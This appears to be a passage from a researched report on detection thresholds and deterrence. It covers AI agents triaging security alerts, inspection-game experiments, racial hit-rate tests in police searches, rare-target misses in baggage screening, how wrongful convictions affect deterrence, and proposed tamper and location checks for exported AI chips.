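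Tsegai and colleagues tested whether AI agents can investigate alerts themselves. They replayed a recorded four-day attack on a simulated company and gave the agents 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack. Agents using five existing methods dismissed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. The agents often closed a case because a search found nothing, although other searches might still have found evidence. The researchers then designed a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts on to human analysts.

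About 95% of the alerts that this system escalated were true, but 18% of all alerts in the test came from the attack. If only one alert in 1,000 had, the same error rates would have made about 8% of the escalated alerts true. The test was also easier than it looks, because two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. An analyst who escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have missed just five attack alerts. The attack was recorded, so the attacker could not be deterred or change tactics, and the experiment measures only detection.

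### Attackers beyond the reach of a penalty

Deterrence in all these models requires a penalty. If b is zero, d* cannot be above zero, and everyone who stands to gain will attack. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu note that a detector may be worth less than their model implies if penalties are hard to enforce. An anonymous criminal in another country may have little to fear from an alarm beyond losing access, whereas an employee could lose a job or go to prison. Axelsson's fixed intrusion rate is therefore a reasonable approximation for many outside attackers but not for insiders. If a company faces both, a stricter threshold will probably deter mainly insiders, and the detector's value against outsiders will come from the damage it stops.

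In Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu's model, a firewall blocks suspicious traffic from outside but doesn't deter hacking by the users who get past it, because a blocked outsider faces no penalty. A well-configured detector does deter hacking, so the firm can relax the firewall and reduce its false alarms. In their numerical example, adding the detector reduces the share of legitimate outsiders that the firewall wrongly blocks from 13.4% to 9.5%, while the share of illegitimate outsiders it stops falls from 55% to 49%.

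These results come from a model, not from data on real hackers. The model also covers only one firm, and Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu note that hackers may move to a different target. They cite Cremonini and Nizovtsev, who found that a security measure protects a firm better when attackers can compare potential victims, because attackers then put more effort into the weaker ones. Some attacks that a firm believes it has deterred may have moved to other firms, in which case total harm has fallen by less than the firm would infer from its own records.

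## Vehicle searches, laboratory games and baggage screening: how people behave

The models so far assume that violators and inspectors respond to each other. Police records can be used to test this, because officers often have to write down whom they searched and what they found.

### Hit rates on a Maryland highway

Economists call the share of searches that turn up contraband the hit rate. It is a predictive value in which the officer's decision to search takes the place of an alarm. *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 1999) used the hit rate to test whether police were racially prejudiced.

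In their model, drivers decide whether to carry drugs, and officers decide whom to search. Suppose a search costs an officer a third of what a drug find is worth. In equilibrium, as with the Munich ticket checks, each side leaves the other indifferent between its two choices. A third of each type of driver therefore carry drugs, so a third of searches succeed whatever the driver's type.

Officers may still search some groups more often than others. A driver who gains u by carrying drugs unsearched and loses j when caught is indifferent between carrying drugs and not when the chance of a search is u/(u+j). Officers therefore search a third of the drivers for whom u is half of j, but only a tenth of those for whom u is a ninth of j. The hit rate is the same in both groups, but an innocent driver in the first is more than three times as likely to be searched.

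Prejudice would make hit rates differ between groups. An officer who likes searching one group acts as if those searches took less effort, and keeps searching that group even when a smaller share of the searches succeed. Researchers can apply this test without knowing everything the officer saw, such as tinted windows or a nervous driver, because without prejudice the hit rate should be the same for every type of driver.

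The data come from records that a lawsuit settlement required the Maryland State Police to keep. They cover 1,582 searches on Interstate 95 between January 1995 and January 1999. About 63% of the searched drivers were Black, compared with 18% of motorists on that road in a 1996 study. If the 18% figure is right, Black drivers were about eight times as likely as other drivers to be searched.

Knowles and colleagues report that officers found drugs on 34% of the Black drivers they searched and 32% of the white drivers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hit rate for Hispanic drivers was 11%, which in the model indicates prejudice against them, though the sample included only 97 Hispanic drivers. If the police care only about large finds, however, the same test suggests bias against white drivers.

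Taken literally, the model implies that about a third of all drivers carried drugs. It is more believable as a description of the few drivers whom officers seriously consider searching.

### Do drivers respond?

The test relies on drivers reacting to the search rate. Suppose they don't, and an unprejudiced officer searches everyone who seems at least 30% likely to carry drugs. In one group, half of these suspects have a 30% chance of carrying and half have a 40% chance. In another, half have a 30% chance and half have an 80% chance. The hit rates are 35% and 55%, although the officer applies the same standard to both groups. A prejudiced officer could also apply different standards and get equal hit rates. Economists call this the infra-marginality problem. It disappears if drivers react, because officers would search everyone in the 80% category until carrying drugs was no longer worth the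 risk.

Anwar and Fang, in *An Alternative Test of Racial Prejudice in Motor Vehicle Searches*, partly avoid the problem by comparing troopers of different races. They found that Florida troopers of different races searched differently, but they could not show that any group was prejudiced relative to another. Antonovics and Knight (2004), in *A New Look at Racial Profiling*, used Boston records that give the race of both driver and officer. Officers were more likely to search drivers of a different race from their own, which is hard to explain if all officers care only about finding drugs.

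Knowles and colleagues also acknowledge that the police may be unable to search some strongly tempted drivers often enough to deter them, because an officer who is searching one car cannot stop the next. Dharmapala and Ross (2003), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, generalized the model to allow for offenders whom the police never observe. They concluded that the Maryland data could then fit prejudice against Black drivers, prejudice in their favor, or no prejudice.

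Persico and Todd, in *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement*, replied that the test still works when officers differ in their prejudices and search costs, and when motorists differ in what they gain from crime. They applied it in Wichita and again found a pattern consistent with police trying to maximize successful searches. But Feigenberg and Miller (2020), in *Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Cannot Be Justified by Efficiency*, found that Texas troopers' hit rates were unrelated to how often they searched. They argue that troopers could search all groups equally often without finding less contraband.

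Equal hit rates are therefore weak evidence that drivers respond to the risk of being searched. If officers can hardly tell who is carrying drugs, and all groups carry them equally often, hit rates will be equal even if drivers ignore that risk.

Announced speed checks provide a more direct test. Police in the Belgian province of East Flanders published the place and approximate time of some radar checks, which they rotated at random. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, analyzed records of 6.5 million cars and 206,146 tickets. They compared drivers at announced and unannounced checks to estimate how much additional policing deters speeding. They concluded that the value of the lives additional policing would save was close to its cost.

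They also explain why announcing a concentrated check can work better than spreading the same effort evenly. Suppose 50 of 100 people will break the law unless they are certain to be caught, and the police can check 50 people. If the police choose at random, all 50 offend and the police catch about 25. If the police instead announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, half of the population, only the 25 would-be offenders with other eye colors offend. Crime halves, but the hit rate falls from 50% to zero, so officers judged by their hit rates would have no reason to adopt the better policy.

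### Inspection games played for money

In a laboratory, researchers can set both sides' payoffs and observe every choice. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people in Leipzig play 30 rounds of an inspection game. Half could steal from one another, and with each theft the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. The others were inspectors, who could spend 5 points to check a player and earned 10 if they uncovered a theft. The fine for a detected theft was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the rest. Inspections never erred, so nobody could be wrongly punished.

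In equilibrium, the size of the fine should affect only the inspectors, as Tsebelis argued. The ranges in the table cover the middle half of the rounds.

| Fine | Predicted theft | Observed theft | Predicted inspection | Observed inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, played first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| 25, played second | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| 25, played first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
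| 6, played second | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |

Rauhut (2006), in *Crime and Punishment*, estimated that the heavier fine lowered theft by 21 percentage points and inspection by 15. The equilibrium prediction was no change in theft and a 63-point drop in inspection.

Both sides reacted to each other, but much too weakly. Under the low fine, more than half of the players stole, so inspectors would have earned most by checking every time. Under the high fine, theft was usually below 50% and the average check lost money, but inspectors kept checking. Rauhut and Junker reproduced this pattern with simulated players whose decisions were about half random. Rauhut (2009) adds in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* that people learn only slowly in this game.

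This sluggishness also lowered the hit rate. In equilibrium, half of all checks should uncover a theft whatever the fine. In Leipzig, inspectors did not reduce their checks as much as the theory predicts under the heavier fine. This strengthened deterrence, so a smaller share of players stole. Because inspectors could not tell who had stolen, their checks uncovered a theft less often.

*Costly State Verification and Management Control Systems* (Banerjee, Sen and Srikant, 2018) reports an experiment in Kolkata that came closer to the problem of ambiguous alarms. Business students were paired as employees and managers. Each project returned either nothing or 100 with equal probability, and only the employee saw the result. The employee owed the manager half but could falsely report that the project had failed, and the manager could then pay to check. A report of failure is like an alarm that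 may have an innocent explanation, because honest employees also have to report failures.

If a check costs 35 and exposing a lie earns the manager 100, the manager is indifferent between checking and not checking when 35% of the reported failures are lies. In equilibrium, employees with successful projects lie 54% of the time. If the employee's penalty and the manager's reward for an exposed lie are both only 80, this rises to 78%. The 58 participants in the first study lied more under the weaker penalty, as the theory predicts when the inspector keeps the fine.

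But only eight of the fourteen comparisons in that study came out as predicted. Three of the predictions were that managers would check equally often whether the project was worth 100 or 150, and all three failed because managers checked somewhat more when it was worth 150. Like the Leipzig players, they reacted to their own payoffs, although the equilibrium rate of checking depends on the other side's. In a second study, managers could buy a technology that made lying impossible, but they often preferred to keep checking even when the technology was more efficient.

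In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) asked what people infer about detection from the size of a penalty. Their 675 participants played once, in groups of three. One member could take 1,500 points intended for the Red Cross. Another paid for a detection probability between 25% and 85%. The potential taker knew the penalty, which ranged from 100 to 1,900 points, but not the detection probability.

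Heavier penalties again reduced violations. When one participant set the penalty and another set the detection probability, the regression estimates imply that about 74% of participants who expected low detection took the money at the smallest penalty, compared with 32% at a penalty of 1,300. When a participant had chosen the penalty, heavier penalties were associated with more detection, the reverse of the Leipzig result. But these enforcers earned nothing by catching anyone, so they had no financial reason to follow the inspection game's equilibrium.

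The potential takers did not anticipate this. About a third expected more detection at higher penalties, and another third expected less. On average, their estimates hardly changed with the penalty. An inspector who improves detection probably has to publicize the improvement, because people do not reliably infer it from other signs of strictness.

### Missing what is rare

The laboratory inspectors chose how often to check, but their checks always worked. A person screening baggage can look at every bag and still miss a weapon. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Volunteers searching images of simulated baggage missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

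Training does not remove the effect. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer into the normal workload of a hospital, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of them, compared with 12% of the same cancers in a session where half the cases were positive. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that experimenters have also found the effect in US airport screeners.

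People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target if it rarely appears. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analyzed millions of searches from an airport security game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A screener who stays alert to pocketknives because they are common may therefore still miss a bomb, which is rare.

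Part of the effect is a move along the ROC curve. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers become less willing to say a target is present, so false alarms fall along with detections. On the bell curves three standard deviations apart, a threshold that raised misses from 7% to 30% would reduce false alarms from 6% to 0.7%. But searchers also look at fewer objects before giving up, which makes the test itself worse because they are deciding on less information.

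Successful deterrence can therefore weaken itself by raising β. Suppose screeners examine every bag, and smugglers gain four times as much from success as they lose if caught. Ignoring false alarms, smuggling pays only if screeners miss more than 20% of contraband. If one bag in ten contained contraband, screeners with the error rates from the 2005 experiment would miss 16% of it, and smuggling would decline. If only one bag in a hundred did, they would miss 30%, and smuggling would pay again. Interpolating between these figures suggests smuggling would settle at around one bag in 20.

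In the treaty game, violations persisted because an inspector who was sure of compliance would stop inspecting. In baggage screening, violations persist even if the authorities keep their promise to screen every bag, because the authorities cannot guarantee that screeners will pay attention. The cycle might be slow, since smugglers would first have to notice that screeners had become less effective, and the participants in the Red Cross experiment were poor at guessing detection rates.

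### Test items and other remedies

Most attempts to counter the effect have failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried several, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling searchers whether they were right. This also increased false alarms.

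Becker and colleagues describe a method that eliminated the effect. Searchers had to pick the object that most resembled a target, even when no target was present, which amounts to raising an alarm on every bag. When a later study asked searchers to decide whether the object they had chosen was a target, the effect came back. Paying people more for finding rare targets improves detection, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rarity had a stronger influence than reward.

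Becker and colleagues had more success with test items scattered through the work. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 test displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each, significantly improved detection in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. The students also took longer to decide that no T was present, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

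In a later experiment with two different targets, the benefit depended on how often the test items matched the target. Test items that rarely contained an O did little to help people find Os. Feedback alone did not explain the improvement, which seems to come from making targets appear more common.

That could require many test items. In the first experiment, they raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. If one bag in 1,000 contained a real violation, raising the apparent rate to 10% would take about one test item for every nine real bags. In some settings, a second screener may be a better use of the time, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection beyond what double screening achieved.

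Many countries already require airports to use a similar system, called Threat Image Projection. It adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners immediately when they have spotted one. It is meant mainly to train and monitor screeners, and those whose monthly scores are too low have to take remedial training.

Monitoring of this kind is especially useful when deterrence works, because there are then too few real violations to estimate how often the inspector misses them. If a screener finds 180 of 200 test items, the detection probability is about 90%, give or take four percentage points. That estimate applies only to threats that resemble the test images, and a smuggler who knows what the images look like can choose a different kind of item.

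## Court judgments: whether to act on weak evidence in order to deter

A court normally asks how likely the defendant is to have broken the rule. In most American civil cases, the plaintiff has to show that a violation is more likely than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which legal scholars sometimes equate with a probability of about 95%. The treaty inspector who announced a threshold instead chose it to deter the inspectee from cheating. When it succeeded, every alarm was false, so a judge applying the civil standard would have dismissed them all.

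Legal economists disagree about whether the threshold for punishment should depend on the probability of guilt or on the effect on conduct. The answer depends partly on how much wrongful punishment weakens deterrence.

### When the violator keeps the gain

In the treaty game, a violator whom the inspector catches loses the gain d. A polluter who pays a fine may keep the money it saved by polluting. Ivan Png analyzed this kind of case in 1986. Let s be the fine, 1−β the chance that a violator has to pay it, and α the chance that someone who complied has to pay it. On average, violating then pays d − (1−β)s and complying pays −αs. Compliance is at least as good when

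d ≤ (1 − β − α)s

Deterrence depends on the gap between the chance of punishing the guilty and the chance of punishing the innocent, and both kinds of error narrow the gap equally. *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence* (Garoupa and Rizzolli, 2012) gives an example with a $50 fine. If courts convict half of all offenders and no innocent people, crime pays only for someone who gains more than $25. If they also convict 10% of innocent people, staying honest costs $5 on average, so crime pays for anyone who gains more than $20. The threshold would also fall to $20 if courts convicted 40% of offenders and no innocent people.

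In the treaty game, each additional percentage point of β (missed violations) weakens deterrence in proportion to b+d, and each additional point of α (false alarms) weakens it in proportion to f. With the values used earlier (b = 9, d = 1, f = 1), a point of β therefore weakens deterrence ten times as much as a point of α. Png's case corresponds to f = b+d, because a violator who pays the fine still keeps the gain d, while an innocent person loses the whole fine. A false accusation then hurts more than a justified one, as in Weissenberger's model.

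### Stealing ten euros

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested whether the two errors do equal damage. Students in Milan decided whether to steal €10 from an anonymous partner. Thieves kept the €10 but risked a €10 fine. Everyone knew how likely the fine was for thieves and for honest players.

In the first study, 48 students each faced every version of the game. When all thieves and no honest players paid the fine, stealing brought no profit, and 29% stole. When half of the thieves escaped the fine, 81% stole. When all thieves and half of the honest players paid it, 87% stole. When a quarter of thieves escaped the fine and a quarter of honest players paid it, 77% stole. In each version with errors, stealing raised a player's expected payoff by €5.

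In the second study, another 144 students made a single decision each, in four groups of 36.

| Error | Starting money | Honest player ends with | Thief ends with | Share who stole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of thieves escape the fine | €10 | €10 | €10 or €20 | 75% |
| Half of honest players pay the fine | €10 | €0 or €10 | €10 | 92% |
| Half of thieves escape the fine | €0 | €0 | €0 or €10 | 94% |
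| Half of honest players pay the fine | €20 | €10 or €20 | €20 | 78% |

Wrongful fines seem more damaging in the first two rows, where the difference is six people, but the pattern reverses in the last two. Theft was more common when the choice affected whether a player ended with €0 or €10 than when it affected whether they ended with €10 or €20. The students apparently cared more about their first ten euros than their second. After allowing for this, Rizzolli and Stanca found no difference between the effects of the two errors.

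For risk-averse people with the same starting wealth, then, wrongful punishment probably harms deterrence somewhat more than Png's formula implies. The size of the overall effect is less certain. The error rates of 25% and 50% were very high, and the second study had no error-free version, so the evidence for the jump from 29% comes only from the first 48 students.

Later experiments changed the setting instead of repeating the study exactly. In *Judicial Error and Cooperation* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2014), an authority punishes people for not contributing to a common fund and makes both kinds of error. Rizzolli and Tremewan revised the Milan design and added punishments other than fines.

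### The wrong act and the wrong person

Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, argues that Png's result holds for only some offenses. Police using a faulty radar gun may accuse a driver of speeding when nobody sped. Lando calls this a mistake about the act. If the police instead misread a license plate, they fine the wrong driver for a real offense. This is a mistake about identity, and it can happen to drivers whether or not they speed.

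Let ε be the chance of paying for somebody else's offense. A speeder expects to pay (1−β)s + εs, and a careful driver expects to pay εs. The difference is (1−β)s, so ε doesn't affect the decision to speed.

Lando gives the example of a person who considers robbing a bank. If they stay home, nobody can wrongly convict them of the robbery, because no robbery took place. They might still go to prison for someone else's crime, but robbing the bank would not remove that risk.

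He accepts that a wrongful conviction may end the search for the real offender, but expects the effect to be small. Even if courts convicted the wrong person for 10% of offenses, and 30% of those cases would otherwise have led to the real offender, the chance of punishing an offender would fall by only three percentage points.

Garoupa and Rizzolli reply that whenever a court convicts the wrong person of a real crime, the offender escapes. In their example, a 10% risk of conviction for someone else's crime reduces the chance of convicting an offender for their own crime from 50% to 40%. Crime then pays again for anyone who gains more than $20 from it. But their basic model assumes that whenever an offender escapes, someone else is convicted. Many real crimes go unsolved, and a wrongful conviction does not help an offender whom the police would never have found. Lando's smaller estimate therefore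 seems more plausible, except where offenders can frame someone.

An inspector's false alarm is usually a mistake about the act, since it can occur when nobody has violated. Even for this kind of mistake, Lando and Mungan (2018), in *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence*, dispute that wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals matter equally. An earlier version of their paper points out that people who comply are generally less likely to end up in court. Suppose half of all violators go to court but only 5% of those who comply. One more wrongful acquittal per 100 trials of violators then narrows Png's gap by 0.5 points, while one more wrongful conviction per 100 trials of innocent people narrows it by 0.05 points.

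Mistakes about the act can even strengthen deterrence when people can choose how carefully to comply. Lando notes that drivers who distrust the radar may stay well below the speed limit.

### Three rules for the same evidence

If the only aim is to maximize Png's gap, a court should punish whenever the evidence is more likely under guilt than under innocence. A laxer rule would raise the chance of punishing the innocent (α) more than the chance of punishing the guilty (1−β). With the bell curves three standard deviations apart, the best threshold is 1.5, which punishes 93% of the guilty and 7% of the innocent.

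This rule does not depend on the violation rate. If 2% of people violate, a reading of 1.5 has only a 2% chance of coming from a violator. A court that required a probability of guilt above 50% would punish only when the reading was above 2.8, and it would punish only 58% of the guilty.

Lando (2002), in *When is the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard Optimal?*, imagines two subcultures, one where hardly anyone would consider theft and another where almost everyone steals when it pays. The police bring identical evidence against a member of each. A court that decides by the probability of guilt might convict only the second person, but a court that cares only about deterrence would treat them alike. The deterrence rule may punish people who are probably innocent, but it does not hold a defendant's background against them.

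Kaplow (2011), in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, objects that a rule designed only to deter ignores how innocent people change their conduct. Doctors may turn away high-risk patients for fear of a mistaken malpractice verdict, and companies may avoid promotional prices that an antitrust court could misread. Kaplow calls this chilling. In his model, the court should relax its threshold until, for a slight further relaxation,

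harmful acts deterred × (harm − offender's gain) = innocent acts chilled × gain from each

Neither side of this equation contains the probability that a particular defendant is guilty.

Suppose a region has 1,000 factories that could secretly dump waste into a river and 1,000 others that could use a legal process that leaves similar traces. A regulator tests the water beside every factory. It finds strong traces at half of the factories that dump and at none that use the legal process. It finds weak traces at 40% of those that dump and 5% of those that use the legal process. The fine is 100, and each case of dumping causes 500 in harm.

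In Region A, 900 factories would each save 40 by dumping, 90 would each save 80, and 10 would each save 200. In Region B, 800 factories would each save 40 and 200 would each save 200. In both regions, the legal process is worth 20 to most of its potential users, but for 50 of them it is worth only 4.

| Region | Regulator fines | Factories that dump | Factories that use the legal process | Chance that a weak trace comes from dumping |
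|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong traces only | 100 | 1,000 | 44% |
| A | Strong and weak traces | 10 | 950 | 8% |
| B | Strong traces only | 200 | 1,000 | 62% |
| B | Strong and weak traces | 200 | 950 | 63% |

A regulator that required guilt to be more likely than not would fine weak traces only in Region B, while one that followed Kaplow's rule would fine them only in Region A. In Region A, fining weak traces raises the expected fine for dumping from 50 to 90 and stops 90 factories from dumping. Each of them would have saved 80 by dumping and caused 500 in harm, so the total benefit is 37,800. The policy also puts an expected fine of 5 on the legal process, which leads the 50 factories that gain least from that process to stop using it, at a cost of 200. In Region B, fining weak traces makes 50 legal users stop and deters no one from dumping. A regulator that only wanted to widen Png's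 gap would fine weak traces in both regions, because they are eight times as likely under dumping as under the legal process.

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, compares the choice to a medical decision. A doctor would not recommend surgery just because a disease was more than 50% likely, without asking what good and harm the surgery could do. He also warns against judging a legal system by its ratio of correct to mistaken punishments, because a system in which everyone breaks the law and courts punish at random never punishes an innocent person.

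A stricter standard of proof can even increase the number of wrongful convictions. Suppose the police investigate 100 crimes a year and 2% of the investigations end in a wrongful conviction. If a stricter standard halves that rate but weaker deterrence triples the number of crimes, wrongful convictions rise from two a year to three.

### Punishing people who are probably innocent

In Region A, Kaplow's rule fines about 57 factories, of which 48 did nothing wrong. He treats a fine as a transfer of money, so the only harm he counts from these mistakes is the legal activity they discourage. Someone who thinks wrongful punishment is unjust will count a further loss for each innocent factory fined. In this example, fining factories on weak traces remains the better policy until that loss exceeds about 790 per factory, nearly eight times the fine. Many people would consider a loss that large too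 high for a modest fine but not for a prison sentence.

Hylton and Khanna (2007) write in *A Public Choice Theory of Criminal Procedure* that the most common defense of rules favoring the accused is that false convictions do more social harm than false acquittals, because the state takes away an innocent person's liberty. Lando thinks deterrence gives too little support to the case for protecting the innocent, so that case has to rest on fairness or on the harm that punishment does.

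Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) argue that the cost of punishment alone can justify a high standard of proof, because prisons are expensive and each acquittal avoids that expense. Kaplow replies that a high standard also weakens deterrence, which produces more offenders to punish. In Region A, fining people on weak traces raises the number of punishments only from 50 to 57, so even if each punishment were expensive, the added cost would be a weak reason not to do it.

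Wrongful punishment may also damage the law's legitimacy. Rizzolli and Stanca explain that a wrongful acquittal leaves the rule unquestioned, whereas a wrongful conviction punishes someone for doing what the law required. This matters if people obey the law mainly because they think they should. Tyler (2024) reports that studies typically find weak deterrence effects. In one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use. A rule that slightly increased fear of punishment but reduced respect for the law could therefore reduce compliance.

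The Milan experiment found no sign of this, but its participants had no lasting relationship with the authority that fined them. Their choices were also private, so the experiment could not measure the effect of public shame. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, points out that frequent wrongful convictions make a criminal record less meaningful, which would weaken the stigma that helps deter crime.

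Judges might also refuse to apply a threshold based on deterrence. Liu (2018), in *Reasonable Doubt and Beyond*, notes that models like Kaplow's assume courts will keep to the threshold they announce. In Region A, a judge would have to fine factories on weak traces that have an 8% chance of being true. If judges refused and factories learned of it, dumping would rise until 44% of weak traces were true. That is still below one half, so judges who required guilt to be more likely than not would still refuse.

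Some judges may instead convict and reduce the penalty. Sarel (2020), in *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?*, found that American defendants whom courts later exonerated had received lower sentences than other convicts. Among the exonerated, sentences were higher when the evidence had looked stronger. Lighter penalties for innocent people reduce the damage that wrongful convictions do to deterrence, but a judge can easily make the penalties too light. In Region A, a fine of 50 for weak traces would not stop the 90 factories from dumping, and it would still punish about 50 innocent ones. A fine of 78 would stop all 90 without driving anyone away from the legal process. A judge who reduced the fine only because the evidence was doubtful would have no reason to choose 78.

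## Governed AI chips: what a tamper alarm would be and who bears its costs

A regulator of AI chips would face the same choice as the regulator testing rivers for waste, because much of its evidence would be weak. It would also start with very little experience. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed four main ways to learn whether someone has moved, opened or misused a governed chip: timing its replies over the internet, sealing it in an enclosure with sensors, having it sign reports about its own work, and sending inspectors. As of late 2026, only inspection is established practice. Nvidia is developing a location check, and its chips can already sign some kinds of report, but sealed enclosures for AI chips are still a proposal.

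### The Chip Security Act

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces US restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips, especially to China. The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in May 2025, would make the department require a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether somebody has diverted an exported chip. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

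In July, senators planned to add the bill to the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). In mid-November, Rehman wrote in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that negotiations were continuing and the final text was due in December.

The committee's version gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and lets it choose the mechanism. Either periodic on-site audits or location checks over the internet would be enough. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. Advance notice helps an owner who has something to hide on the premises, but it is less useful to an owner who has already sold the chips abroad.

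The industry questions whether location checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says staff from Nvidia, which belongs to the association, privately told him the company could implement the rules. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

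Tamper alarms in the strict sense would come later, if at all. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarizes a Senate version that orders a one-year study of tamper prevention and workload verification. The department could then require these measures within another two years. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, so someone would have to decide which alarms are credible.

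### Location checks

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. The alarm is the lack of a fast enough reply, which could mean that the chip is too far away but could also result from a busy network, a rerouted cable, a failed network card or a server that the owner has switched off.

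Mistakes in the records can cause errors too. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes an attempt to locate a rented GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common kind of AI chip) from 169 machines around the world. One machine returned a physically impossible time because its operator had registered the wrong location. The method could only narrow the GPU's location to the correct continent, which is not enough to tell Malaysia from China. More reference servers near high-risk countries should improve the results.

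Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think such checks could be ready in about a year. They cite estimates of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers. A rudimentary prototype has worked on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia's own version will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years and warns of low precision. Neither paper gives a false alarm rate. The checks cannot cover chips in transit or in a warehouse, which normally don't respond.

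A location check is useful only if the right chip replies. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tested a way to recognize a chip by tiny manufacturing differences. Parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order they reach it in differs from chip to chip. They ran the test 480 times on 24 GPUs, then matched some of the runs against the rest. They identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time from the better of two runs.

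The remaining 1.2% of readings from a genuine chip matched a different chip, which is the closest thing to a published false alarm rate for a governed chip. With thousands of chips on file, close matches would be more common. Tee and Happel have not yet established that the fingerprint survives transport, power cycling and changes in temperature, which every exported chip goes through. Each run also takes about 2.9 seconds, and a 0.1% variation in that time would add 290 kilometers to the uncertainty about the chip's distance.

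### Sealed enclosures

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes several sensors that could detect a break in an enclosure. Some measure the electrical resistance or capacitance of a fine conductor embedded in the walls. Others measure light, radiation, voltage, how quickly the temperature changes, or radio waves inside the enclosure. Heat, vibration, aging and ordinary repairs could affect many of these readings. A single AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which coolant or air has to carry to the enclosure wall or through it.

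Petrie and Aarne distinguish two purposes for the enclosure. If a treaty only needs to reveal past violations, an enclosure that shows signs of tampering when examined is enough. A state willing to break its promises openly would not mind leaving signs, so against such a state the enclosure would have to disable the chip before anyone could remove the safeguards.

In some designs, each chip would regularly send an "all OK" message, and inspectors would investigate any chip that missed one. A chip that had detected tampering and erased its keys would then look much the same to a remote inspector as a chip with a broken power supply.

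The proposal lists "infrequent false positives" as a design goal but doesn't say how infrequent. Petrie and Aarne found only four products with the top US government rating for physical security, all for cryptographic processors, and their makers publish little about how they work. The best published error rates come from the needle experiments on ordinary computers. In the ten-day server trial, Staat and colleagues detected a 1 mm needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, with the threshold set just high enough to avoid false alarms. With radio components costing less than $5 each, they detected it at 90 to 108 positions. They tested only the part of the server that the sensor covered well, and they warn that shipping exposes a device to humidity, shocks and a wider range of temperatures.

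*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that adapting enclosures to AI chips may take substantial work. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in safeguards would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on them. If a manufacturer started now, this would happen around 2030 at the earliest. Adding enclosures to existing chips would be faster but probably less secure.

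### Signed usage reports

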